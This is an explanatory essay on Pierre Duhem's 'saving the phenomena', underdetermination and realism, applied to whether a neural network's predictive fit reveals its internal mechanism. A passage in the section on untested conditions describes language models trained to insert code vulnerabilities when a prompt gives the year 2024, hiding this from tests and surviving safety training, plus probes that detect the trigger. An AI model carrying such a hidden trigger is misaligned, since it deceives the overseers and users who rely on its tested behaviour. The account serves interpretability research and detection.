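# Duhem's "saving the phenomena" and what predictive fit shows about a neural network's mechanism

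## Prediction, explanation and mechanism: what is being asked

To save the phenomena is to reproduce what people observe, without claiming that the means of doing so exist in reality. The phrase comes from ancient Greek astronomy, where it meant devising a geometrical scheme from which the planets' observed motions followed. The French physicist and historian of science Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) applied it to physical theory in general. He argued that a hypothesis that saves the phenomena, in a phrase from his *To Save the Phenomena* (1908), "need not be true or even likely". Successful prediction shows only that the hypothesis may be true, because another hypothesis might save the same phenomena just as well.

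Interpretability researchers study what happens inside artificial neural networks. When a network, an algorithm or an analysis tool predicts well, they often infer from this what mechanism the network contains. Duhem's thesis casts doubt on that inference, since good predictions may be consistent with several incompatible mechanisms. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

"Explanation" means different things in Duhem's philosophy of physics and in interpretability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, Duhem took an explanation to be a metaphysical account of what material things really are, and he held that physics should represent and classify laws instead of explaining them. Interpretability researchers use the word more modestly, for a hypothesis about how a network computes its outputs.

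### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its basic element, the unit or artificial neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and 3, and a constant of −1, the sum is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, so the unit outputs 3. This output is called the unit's activation. Engineers arrange the units in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations vary with the network's input.

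Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly use a design known as the transformer. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers, or vector. Every layer adds two things to that vector. Components known as attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text. A block of ordinary units, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. In outline, a layer computes

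new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

The vector at any depth is therefore the original vector plus everything earlier layers have added. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that this running sum lets researchers split the computation into contributions from separate components.

A training program sets the network's weights automatically. It feeds the network a passage of text, compares the network's prediction of the next token with the token that follows, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this a great many times. Engineers therefore know the training procedure exactly, but not the solution it produced, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes as taking the form of billions of weighted connections.

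This is an unusual kind of ignorance, because anyone with access to the weights can read every number in the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the full record of a network's computation on a given input a "straightforward explanation". This record always exists and amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output. But it is rarely a good explanation, because it covers only one input and leaves out any concepts the network may have learned. For a large network, it also consists of billions of multiplications and additions.

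### Probes, interventions and circuits

Researchers hope to find the mechanism, meaning the parts, operations and causal connections by which the network produces its output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) connect this aim to a long discussion in the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. On that account, knowing a mechanism goes beyond describing regularities because it indicates how to change the phenomenon.

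A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a quantity off a network's activations. To test whether a certain layer carries information about grammar, for example, they record its activations for many words, label each word by part of speech, and train the probe on some of these examples. If the probe then labels the remaining words correctly, the layer probably carries the information, but the network may not use it. The probe may also owe its success to its own capacity to fit patterns. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend training the same probe on random labels for comparison. The difference between the two accuracies, known as selectivity, indicates how much the activations themselves contribute.

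An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's internal activity, made to see what happens to the output. In the most common form, activation patching, a researcher runs the network on an input, replaces the activations of one component with other values, and lets the rest of the computation proceed normally. The effect of the component is

effect = score of the normal run − score of the altered run,

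where the score might be the network's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. The replacement values can be zeros, averages, or the activations that the same component had on a different input. Researchers call this last case an interchange intervention. For example, a network might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one component's activations from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run changes the answer to "Rome", then the component carries information that the network uses in choosing the city. It is harder to interpret an intervention that changes nothing, since a network may hold the same information in a second place or reach the answer by another path.

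A circuit is a subset of a network's components, together with the connections between them, that researchers say produces a given behaviour. One of the best understood circuits continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs predicts C. An attention head in the first layer writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C holds information about the earlier B. At the final B, a head in the second layer uses that information to find and attend to the position of C, and raises the probability that C comes next.

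Researchers test whether a proposed circuit is necessary for a behaviour by removing it and checking whether the behaviour deteriorates. They test whether it is sufficient by leaving it intact, overwriting everything outside it with activations from an altered input, and checking whether the behaviour survives. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

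These techniques give interpretability an advantage over the astronomy Duhem wrote about. Astronomers could watch the planets but not move them, whereas a researcher with access to a network can alter any activation and rerun the computation. How far this removes the underdetermination is disputed.

### Three inferences from fit to mechanism

Predictive fit is how closely a network, an algorithm or an explanation reproduces a stated set of observations. Researchers draw conclusions about mechanism from several kinds of fit, which are easy to confuse with one another.

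Sometimes the network itself accurately predicts a process in the world, and the researcher concludes that it contains the law governing that process. This inference raises the question closest to the one Duhem asked about physical theories. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how a network can map observations directly to predictions without representing any theory of the underlying entities, and holds that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. It also reports that some networks learn approximations to whole families of dynamical laws, so not all of them should be treated as mere forecasting devices. Each case needs its own evidence. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), for example, presents a network that predicted the paths of planets very well but showed no tendency toward Newtonian mechanics when researchers adapted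 it to a related task.

In other studies, a researcher proposes an algorithm to predict a network's answers. If the two give the same answers, the researcher concludes that the network runs this algorithm. The network's answers need not be correct, since an algorithm that reproduced them all, mistakes included, would fit perfectly. But a task usually has more than one solution. Williams and colleagues note that this is a common reason for looking inside networks, since success at a task does not indicate how the network carries it out.

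The inference from reconstruction to mechanism concerns the network's internal activity, not its answers. Single units are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train and study a replacement model, a more readable system that imitates all or part of that activity. The inference is that if the imitation is close, the original works the same way as the replacement. Barez and colleagues caution that one widely used kind of replacement only approximates the MLPs it stands in for, so a circuit found in it may cover only part of the network's mechanism. Even a perfect imitation would not settle whether the two work the same way, because the replacement could produce the same activations by different operations.

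Any of these inferences can fail while the others succeed. A network might contain the true law of some process even though a researcher is wrong about how the network applies it. Or a researcher might describe exactly how a network works and find that it relies on rules of thumb rather than a general law.

### What is computed, by which steps, and in what hardware

Two computer programs can produce the same answers by different steps. Selection sort and merge sort, for example, both put a list of numbers in ascending order. Selection sort finds the smallest number in the list and swaps it into first place, then repeats this on the rest of the list until it reaches the end. Merge sort divides the list into two halves, sorts each half, and combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Both programs return the same result for every list, so nobody could tell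 from lists and results alone, however many they had, which program a computer had run.

The difference appears when someone inspects the computation before it finishes, or interferes with it. In the table below, "midway" means after two swaps for selection sort, and after both halves are sorted for merge sort.

| | Selection sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
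| List midway | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| Final list | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Final list if someone changes the first number to 9 midway | 9, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 9, 3 |

Observation from outside can help too, if it records more than the answers. For a list of a thousand numbers, selection sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 9,000, so timing them would probably be enough to tell them apart. Cognitive psychologists have long used reaction times and error patterns in this way to study mental processes they cannot observe directly. Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers neglect such evidence, and that testing a network on unusual cases and studying how it fails can narrow the range of possible mechanisms.

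The neuroscientist David Marr gave the distinction its standard form in 1982. As Ku and colleagues summarise it, the computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps by which the system reaches or approximates that solution, and the implementation level describes how those steps are physically realised. Marr's example was the cash register. At the computational level it follows the rules of arithmetic, so the total doesn't depend on the order in which items are rung up. This description fits both electronic and mechanical tills. The two sorting programs likewise share a computational-level description but differ at the algorithmic level, and either could run on many kinds of machine.

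A description at the computational level can predict a good deal without any knowledge of the steps involved. In theory, a network trained to predict the next token should do better when the correct output is common text than when it is rare, even in tasks where frequency ought not to matter. Ku and colleagues report a test of this in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 but only 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because the number 30 occurs more often in ordinary writing. Knowing the training objective therefore helps predict when GPT-4 will miscount, but it doesn't show what steps GPT-4 uses to count.

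Inferring a network's algorithm from its answers means moving from Marr's first level to his second, and the evidence has to support that move. Analysts who don't state which level they are describing can also seem to disagree when their claims are compatible. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), a study of networks that add numbers the way a clock adds hours, argues that much of the confusion over whether such networks share one solution came from comparisons that ignored the difference between levels.

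### Predictions about untested conditions

A network's mechanism matters in practice mainly because people use claims about it to predict what the network will do in conditions that nobody has tried. The sorting programs are again a simple example. Suppose a user needs only the few smallest numbers in a list and has to stop the program early. Selection sort will already have put some of them at the front, in the right order. Merge sort, stopped before its last step, may have left the smallest number in the middle of the list. Tests on completed runs would not have revealed this difference.

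The same holds for networks, with more at stake. Barez and colleagues observe that two networks that behave identically on a set of inputs may carry out very different computations, one relying on features that remain valid elsewhere and the other on shortcuts that happen to work on the test. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Anyone who tested such a network only on prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have judged it safe. Further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. For this reason, Barez and colleagues count guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs among the tasks that most need knowledge of mechanism. They also include showing that a network lacks some capability, since tests of behaviour can confirm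 only that a capability is present.

Some tasks require less knowledge of a network's mechanism. In a follow-up study, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple probes on the activations of these networks to separate inputs that set off the hidden behaviour from inputs that did not. The probes scored above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. An alarm needs only the information to be present in the activations, whether or not the network uses it in the form the probe detects. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew which inputs triggered it. Their result does not show whether a similar probe would detect a harmful tendency that arose by accident in training, because that depends on how the network represents the tendency.

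## What Duhem meant by saving the phenomena

Duhem developed his view in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), which analyses how physicists build and test theories, and in *To Save the Phenomena*, which follows the same question through two thousand years of astronomy. As a physicist, he had a stake in the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he hoped to derive all of physics and chemistry from thermodynamics, the science of heat and energy. He opposed theories that explained visible events by the hidden motions of tiny bodies.

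### Representation without explanation

*The Aim and Structure* opens with two definitions of a physical theory (Liston 2017, *Duhem*). On one definition, a theory explains a group of experimental laws, and on the other it only summarises and classifies them. An experimental law is a regularity that physicists have found by measurement, such as the rule for how light bends when it enters water. Explaining that rule, in Duhem's metaphysical sense, would mean saying whether light really consists of particles, waves or something else.

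Duhem's treatment of warmth shows how a theory can represent something without explaining it. People can tell that one body is as warm as another, or warmer, but it makes no sense to add two warmths together. *Anti-Scepticism and Epistemic Humility in Pierre Duhem's Philosophy of Science* (Gueguen and Psillos, 2017) describes the procedure. The physicist introduces a number, temperature, and gives equal values to equally warm bodies and higher values to warmer ones. The number stands for the warmth without resembling it. The physicist then connects temperature with other quantities through hypotheses, deduces consequences, and checks them against experiment, without needing to know what heat is.

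Duhem avoided explanation because it would make physics depend on metaphysics. Anyone who tries to explain appearances must assume that a distinct reality lies behind them and decide what kinds of things it may contain. One physicist will accept only particles that push each other on contact, while another will allow attraction across empty space. Each will reject the other's explanations, and physicists will be left with a dispute that philosophers have never settled. According to Liston, Duhem also objected that no metaphysical system is specific enough to yield physical laws. For example, the followers of Descartes and of Leibniz both believed that God's constancy preserves the quantity of motion in the universe, but the Cartesians calculated it as mass times speed and the Leibnizians as mass times the square of the speed, and only experiment could decide between them.

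Duhem also argued from history that explanations contribute little to a theory's success. Descartes stated the law of refraction, which fixes the ratio between the sines of a light ray's angles of incidence and refraction. He explained light as a pressure in a fine matter that fills all bodies. Physicists abandoned the explanation but kept the law. Duhem thought this was typical, and compared the explanatory part of a theory to a parasite on a fully formed organism.

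Gueguen and Psillos doubt that the two parts separate so cleanly. The crystal Iceland spar splits a ray of light in two, and only one ray obeys Descartes's law of refraction. Christiaan Huygens accounted for the other by supposing that light spreads through the crystal in waves of two shapes, spherical and ellipsoidal. The ellipsoids make no sense unless light spreads as a wave, so a hypothesis about hidden reality helped to extend the law, and the extension gives that hypothesis some support. It is less clear how much, because Huygens also believed that the waves travelled through an invisible aether, which physicists have since abandoned.

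### From Plato's problem to Hipparchus

Duhem begins his history of astronomy with a problem that Plato set for mathematicians. Duhem took the problem from Simplicius, a sixth-century AD commentator, whose report had passed through several earlier writers. Plato assumed that the heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles. He asked which combination of such motions would save the appearances of the planets, which seem to speed up, slow down and sometimes turn back. Eudoxus answered with sets of nested spheres, all centred on the Earth. Callippus later changed some of them, according to Duhem only because they failed to match certain observations.

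Aristotle, by contrast, required the spheres to be hard and the Earth to stand still at their centre, because he thought only this arrangement suited the perfect matter of the heavens. He would have rejected a scheme that broke these rules, however well it matched the sky. Duhem calls this the physicist's method and asks what it could add to the astronomer's. It would add nothing if only one combination of circles saved the appearances, but in the second century BC Hipparchus found that two quite different arrangements give the sun the same path.

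### The sun's path, calculated in two ways

The sun appears to move against the stars slightly faster at some times of year than at others, which makes the seasons unequal in length. One way to save this appearance is to have the sun move at a constant speed around an eccentric, a circle whose centre is some distance from the Earth. The sun then looks slower from the Earth when it is on the far side of the circle and faster when it is on the near side. Another way is to have the sun move around an epicycle, a small circle whose centre moves around a larger circle centred on the Earth.

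Let the large circle have a radius of 60 in both arrangements. The centre of the eccentric lies 2.5 from the Earth, and the epicycle has a radius of 2.5. Ptolemy, the most influential of the Greek astronomers, used these proportions for the sun. Now put the Earth at the point (0, 0), and let the horizontal axis point to where the sun is farthest away. Let *a* be an angle that starts at zero in that direction and grows steadily by 360° a year. Two arrows, or vectors, are enough to describe both arrangements:

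short arrow = (2.5, 0)

long arrow = (60 × cos *a*, 60 × sin *a*)

The short arrow never changes, while the long arrow turns once a year. With the eccentric, the short arrow leads from the Earth to the centre of the circle, and the long arrow leads from there to the sun. With the epicycle, the long arrow leads from the Earth to the centre of the small circle, and the short arrow leads from there to the sun. Therefore

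sun on the eccentric = short arrow + long arrow

sun on the epicycle = long arrow + short arrow.

The two positions agree at every moment because the order in which the arrows are added makes no difference. This requires the short arrow to keep the same direction while the centre of the epicycle travels round. The sun must therefore go backwards around the epicycle exactly once a year, relative to the line from the Earth to the epicycle's centre. When *a* is 60°, its cosine is 0.5 and its sine is about 0.866, and the calculation is as follows.

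| | Eccentric | Epicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the Earth | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Position after the first arrow | (2.5, 0) | (30, 51.96) |
| Arrow added next | (30, 51.96) | (2.5, 0) |
| Position of the sun | (32.5, 51.96) | (32.5, 51.96) |

Both calculations place the sun about 61.3 from the Earth, in a direction of about 58°. A sun that moved uniformly around the Earth would have reached 60°. The lag of two degrees is the irregularity that the astronomers wanted to reproduce.

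No measurements of the sun's direction or distance, however accurate or numerous, could favour one of these arrangements. Yet the arrangements differ in what moves in the heavens. Adrastus of Aphrodisias, a later Greek writer, preferred the epicycle. He pictured a hollow shell centred on the Earth, with a solid ball filling the space between its inner and outer surfaces and the planet fixed in the ball. As the shell turned and the ball spun, the planet would trace an epicycle. Duhem remarks that for Adrastus a hypothesis agreed with nature if a competent craftsman could build it in metal or wood. Adrastus based his preference on ideas about what the heavens could contain, not on the sun's positions.

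### Osiander, Bellarmine and the realists

Copernicus first tried out a moving Earth as a useful fiction, found that it saved the phenomena, and came to believe it was true. Duhem thought Copernicus also needed to show that no other hypothesis could save them. When Copernicus's book appeared in 1543, it opened with an unsigned preface by the theologian Andreas Osiander, who told readers that the hypotheses needed only to give correct calculations. His example was the sun's motion, which Hipparchus had found could be described equally well by an eccentric or an epicycle. Osiander said an astronomer may use whichever is easier to grasp.

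Johannes Kepler, who identified Osiander as the author, rejected the preface. He granted that a false hypothesis can lead to a true conclusion by luck, but argued that its falsity will show once people apply it to more varied cases. He also thought that rival hypotheses are never equivalent in every respect, since two that agree in geometry may still have different physical consequences, which astronomers overlook if they consider only positions. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we can never choose between the eccentric and the epicycle for the sun, because it implies that the way to choose is to find evidence other than positions.

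In 1615 Cardinal Robert Bellarmine made Osiander's distinction in a letter to a supporter of Copernicus. He accepted that a moving Earth saved all the appearances, but held that demonstrating that the Earth really moves was "quite another thing". Galileo thought he could prove this by refuting Ptolemy. Duhem objects that refuting one system proves another only if there are no others to consider. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed a third, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the Earth, and it saved the same appearances as Copernicus's.

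Duhem concludes that logic was on the side of Osiander and Bellarmine, but he also gives Kepler and Galileo credit. By insisting that astronomy agree with physics, they led later scientists to require that a single set of hypotheses account for the planets, the tides and falling bodies together. Far fewer hypotheses can meet this demand than could meet Plato's.

Historians have disputed Duhem's account of ancient astronomy. G. E. R. Lloyd, and later Alan Musgrave, argued that many of the astronomers Duhem counted on his side believed their hypotheses described real things. Ragep (1990), in *Duhem, the Arabs, and the history of cosmology*, calls Lloyd Duhem's most severe critic. Some of the evidence in Duhem's own book supports the objection. Aristotle and Adrastus were realists on any reading. Ptolemy gave each planet a shell of a certain thickness that touched the shells of its neighbours,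 which suggests he was interested in more than calculation. In the ancient text on which Duhem relied most, a passage from the Stoic Posidonius, the astronomer takes basic principles from the physicist. The passage limits what astronomers can discover by themselves but doesn't deny that there is a truth to discover.

The objection weakens Duhem's claim that an unbroken tradition of thinkers shared his view. It does not affect the equivalence of the two solar arrangements, which is a theorem and does not depend on what anyone believed. Even Adrastus, a realist, had to look beyond the sun's path to choose between them.

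### Testing hypotheses in groups

The rivals discussed so far fit the observations equally well. Duhem argues in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of *The Aim and Structure*, that even a failed prediction does not rule out a hypothesis in physics for good.

Duhem begins with a science in which testing is simple. Suppose a physiologist believes that the front roots of a spinal nerve control movement and the back roots carry sensation. The physiologist can test this by cutting a front root and observing whether part of the body is paralysed without going numb. Physicists cannot test a hypothesis so directly, because they need other theories to build their instruments and interpret the readings. They deduce a prediction from the hypothesis together with these theories. If the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which.

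Duhem's example concerns polarised light, whose vibrations keep to one direction. Franz Neumann held that they were parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener calculated that if Neumann was right, two beams meeting in a certain way should produce alternating light and dark bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the vibration's kinetic energy. Henri Poincaré pointed out that Neumann's hypothesis is consistent with this result if brightness depends on potential energy instead.

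Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect a patient and has to infer the location of the illness from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the broken one.

A researcher who studies a neural network is in some ways closer to the watchmaker. Removing a component to see which behaviour disappears is much like cutting the nerve root, an experiment whose logic Duhem considered simple. His thesis therefore does not automatically apply to networks. It applies more strongly when the researcher relies on an instrument such as a probe or a replacement model, because the instrument may be the reason a prediction fails. Duhem made the same reservation about physiologists who use thermometers and galvanometers, because they trust the physics behind those instruments.

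Philosophers often combine this argument with a stronger one by the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine and call the result the Duhem–Quine thesis. Quine claimed that people can keep any statement, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duhem claimed only that a failed prediction does not identify the source of the error. He did not claim that every attempt to save a hypothesis would succeed, and he objected when some of his contemporaries extended his analysis beyond physics.

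### Foucault's experiment and the missing rivals

Some scientists hoped to escape these difficulties with a crucial experiment, which would refute one of two rival hypotheses and so establish the other. The standard example concerned the nature of light. If light consists of particles, as Newton thought, water attracts them as they enter, and they speed up. If light is a wave, it slows down. Water's refractive index, a measure of how much it bends light, is about 1.33, so light should travel a third faster in water than in air on Newton's theory, and a quarter slower on the wave theory. Léon Foucault compared the speeds in 1850 and found that light is slower in water.

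Duhem accepted the result but denied that it proved light to be a wave. Foucault had tested Newton's whole system of optics, including assumptions about how matter acts on light particles. Duhem thought that physicists could have devised a particle theory that agreed with the experiment if they had cared to try. Even if the particle hypothesis had been the only doubtful part of the system, its failure would not have proved the wave hypothesis, because physicists can never be sure that they have listed all the possibilities. In geometry, refuting a statement proves its contradictory, but "light is a particle" and "light is a wave in a medium" are not contradictories, since both may be false. By Duhem's time, James Clerk Maxwell had already proposed a third possibility, that light is a periodic electrical disturbance.

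Gueguen and Psillos think Duhem concluded too much from this. The existence of unknown rivals shows that no experiment can prove a theory true. If it also showed that evidence cannot support a theory, nobody could ever have more reason to believe one theory than another. But Foucault's result gave physicists a reason to prefer the wave theory to the existing particle theory, even though a better theory might still appear.

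Duhem held that when logic leaves the matter open, physicists rely on "good sense", a trained judgement of when a theory has become too contrived to be worth repairing. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the particle theory of light for years by adding corrections and auxiliary hypotheses, but gave up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem thought that going on would have been unreasonable, though not illogical. He admitted that good sense is vague, that both sides in a dispute tend to claim it, and that vanity interferes with it. Many later philosophers have found it too psychological to settle anything. Some have tried to replace it with more explicit rules, including methods that calculate how far each result should change the probability of a hypothesis.

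### Natural classification and the discovery of Neptune

Duhem believed that a successful theory can reveal something about the world, even though logic does not force the choice between theories and good sense is fallible. He thought that as physics advances, its ordering of experimental laws comes closer to a natural classification, an ordering that reflects real relations among things. For example, logic permits someone to sort animals by their nervous systems or by their circulation, but one arrangement may correspond better to how the animals are actually related.

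Duhem acknowledged that the methods of physics cannot prove that a theory is a natural classification, so he looked for signs of one in the history of science. He compared physics to a ball in flight. Someone who has watched the ball since it was struck can extend its path and tell where it will land, which a single glance would not reveal. Likewise, a physicist who knows how theories have developed and merged can judge where they are heading.

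Duhem took the successful prediction of something new as a more definite sign. Gueguen and Psillos quote him as saying that the "highest test" of a classification is whether it can predict facts that only later observation will confirm. Physicists make a classification fit the laws they already know, but they cannot have adjusted it to fit a fact that nobody had yet observed. If the prediction succeeds, either they were lucky or the connections in the theory correspond to connections in the world, and Duhem found luck hard to believe.

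Duhem's example was the discovery of Neptune, and his account of it begins with Newton. He argued that Newton could not have derived his law of gravitation from Kepler's laws, as textbooks often say, because the two are inconsistent. Kepler's laws state, among other things, that each planet moves in an ellipse around the sun, but if all bodies attract one another, the planets pull each other slightly off their ellipses. Kepler's laws are only approximately true, and infinitely many different laws of force agree with them to within the error of the observations. A good fit to the ellipses therefore could not show that Newton's law was the correct one.

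Better evidence came from the planets' small departures from elliptical orbits, which astronomers could calculate from Newton's theory and compare with measurements. Uranus departed from its predicted course in a way the known planets did not explain. Astronomers worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 they found Neptune near that position.

Even a success this striking is a fallible sign. Urbain Le Verrier, who had helped calculate Neptune's position, later proposed another unseen planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Albert Einstein accounted for the irregularity with a new theory of gravity. This doesn't refute Duhem's modest claim that novel predictions support the relations in a theory and not its account of what things are made of. Einstein's theory keeps Newton's relation between mass, distance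 and acceleration as a good approximation but drops the idea of a force that acts across empty space.

Duhem's own forecasts were less accurate. He expected physics to develop without atoms, and still expected this after Jean Perrin's experiments had convinced most physicists that atoms exist. Liston concludes that the history of science is a weak guide to its future, since even a historian as expert as Duhem was only partly successful at predicting the course of physics.

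### Whether Duhem was an instrumentalist

Some readers class Duhem as an instrumentalist and others as a realist. Instrumentalists hold that theories are tools for predicting and organising observations, while realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true descriptions of the world, including the parts that nobody can observe. Liston notes that Bas van Fraassen, who thinks science need only fit what is observable, treats Duhem as a model antirealist, and that others describe Duhem as various kinds of realist.

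Instrumentalists and realists can both quote Duhem. He calls the hypotheses of physics "mere mathematical contrivances" at the end of *To Save the Phenomena*, but in *The Aim and Structure* he writes of theories that increasingly reflect a real order. Lugg (1990), in *Pierre Duhem's conception of natural classification*, argues that this second idea is central to Duhem's philosophy. On Lugg's reading, Duhem was defending the independence of physics from metaphysics and was not primarily concerned with whether theoretical entities exist.

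Gueguen and Psillos reach a similar conclusion by separating two questions, as Duhem did. He thought that physical theory gives knowledge of the world, but denied that it should explain everything by mechanisms of matter in motion. They conclude that he was neither an instrumentalist nor a realist in the usual sense, since he thought theories could reveal how hidden things are related but not what they are. This reading makes his statements consistent. It also means that Duhem does not support the view that prediction reveals nothing about what lies behind it.

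### A test for claims about mechanism

Duhem never considered inferring a machine's inner workings from its behaviour, but his arguments, with some adjustment, suggest how to examine such an inference. Taken strictly, Bellarmine's demand for a demonstration would require proof that no conceivable rival fits the facts, a standard that hardly any claim about the world could meet. It is more useful to ask for a definite rival that someone can write down and check, as Hipparchus did with the sun. The rival must also differ in substance, for example by adding a moving sphere, and not just in its units or symbols.

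Whether observations can decide between the eccentric and the epicycle depends on which observations we have, as Kepler saw. Records of the sun's positions alone are not enough, but if someone could touch Adrastus's solid ball, that might settle the matter at once.

The test is therefore whether a rival account fits the existing evidence equally well but describes a different internal mechanism. If one does, that evidence gives no reason to prefer either account. If a serious search has found no such rival, the evidence supports the claim about mechanism but does not prove it.

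## The view that predictive success reveals what a model has learned

Duhem took a successful novel prediction as a sign that a theory had captured real relations among things. Many later philosophers have gone further and treated such success as evidence for what the theory says about the hidden things themselves. Two theorems in AI research are a formal counterpart to their argument. They describe kinds of success that an agent can achieve only by learning how its environment works.

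### The no-miracles argument

In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If electrons did not exist, the success of so many predictions based on them would be an astonishing coincidence. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, sets this out as an inference to the best explanation. Approximately true theories would usually succeed, and the theories of mature sciences do succeed, so those theories are probably approximately true and the things they mention probably exist. Success here includes making correct predictions, guiding effective action and accounting for a broad range of phenomena. Richard Boyd, another leading defender of the argument, held that evidence for a theory ordinarily supports its claims about causes, including unobservable ones.

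The same reasoning seems to apply to a neural network. If it predicts well on data it wasn't trained on, something in its weights presumably matches the process that generated the data. But training alone is reason to expect a good fit on similar data, whatever regularities the network relies on. The argument is stronger when a network predicts well in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

### Successful theories that were false

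Laudan thought the history of science refuted the argument. He listed twelve theories that succeeded in their day although their central terms, as far as we can now judge, refer to nothing. He took the four humours, vital forces and spontaneous generation from medicine and biology, and the theory of catastrophes, including a universal flood, from geology. The rest came from astronomy, physics and chemistry: crystalline spheres, circular inertia, the effluvial theory of static electricity, phlogiston, the caloric and vibratory theories of heat, and the optical and electromagnetic ethers.

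The optical ether is the hardest of these for a realist to dismiss. Augustin Fresnel's theory treated light as a vibration in this ether and implied that the shadow of a circular disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which experimenters then looked for and found. A theory about a medium that does not exist had passed what Duhem called the highest test. Laudan adds that theories about real things can fail for a long time. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents, for example, had little success for some thirty years, until geologists heavily modified it.

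Laudan also estimated that for every successful theory whose terms refer to real things, one could find half a dozen successful theories whose terms do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* objects that there is no agreed way to count theories, and that the evidence for humoral medicine was never comparable to the evidence for current theories. Both objections to the estimate are fair, but Fresnel's bright spot is a problem for realists however many other cases there are.

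In the 1990s Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos replied that success supports only the parts of a theory that produced it. Fresnel's equations for the amount of light that a surface reflects were kept in Maxwell's theory but reinterpreted in terms of electromagnetic fields. On this view, Fresnel's successful predictions depended on the equations and not on the ether. Laudan had already argued that a realist who credits only some parts of a theory loses the reason for believing its deepest claims. Kyle Stanford later objected that realists use today's theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful, so the two answers are bound to match.

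Psillos answers that historians can trace which assumptions a prediction depended on without knowing what later replaced them. That seems right in principle, but it means someone has to analyze the theory to learn which of its claims the success supports. With a neural network, this would mean finding out which components produce the good predictions, and a record of the predictions does not contain that information.

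### Agents that cope with changes in their environment

AI researchers call a system's internal account of how its environment behaves a world model, although *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the term is still ambiguous. The idea that competence requires such a model is old. The "good regulator" theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows that under strong assumptions the best controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, which could be the same response to every state. People often cite the theorem as proof of the much stronger claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

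Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove something closer to the popular claim. They consider an agent that makes a decision, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. The agent's policy is the rule by which it decides. Its regret measures how far it falls short:

regret = average payoff of the best possible policy − average payoff of the agent's policy.

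A causal model of the environment consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. Richens and Everitt show that if an agent has no regret after any of a large set of changes to the environment, a researcher can work out the causal model from the agent's policy alone. The recovered model covers every variable that influences the payoff. If the agent has some small regret, the recovered probabilities contain errors that grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can calculate a good policy for each change.

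The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp in another room is lit, and wins one point if it is right. In past records, the lamp was usually lit when a certain switch was on. The switch may control the lamp, but the records would also fit a sensor that turns the switch on whenever the lamp lights.

A researcher now sets the switch to "on" and gives the agent this information. The researcher adds that someone may have put out the lamp, with a probability of 1 − *q*. If the lamp would otherwise be lit with probability *p*, its overall chance of being lit is *q* × *p*. The best bet changes from "lit" to "dark" when this chance falls below one half, so at the point of change

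*p* = 0.5 / *q*.

If the agent always makes the best bet and changes it at *q* = 0.625, then *p* must be 0.8, which the researcher has learned without looking at the lamp. The researcher then sets the switch to "off" and finds the probability again, this time with a chance that someone has lit the lamp. If the answer is 0.1, the switch controls the lamp. If a sensor had been working the switch, setting it by hand would not affect the lamp, and both probabilities would be the same.

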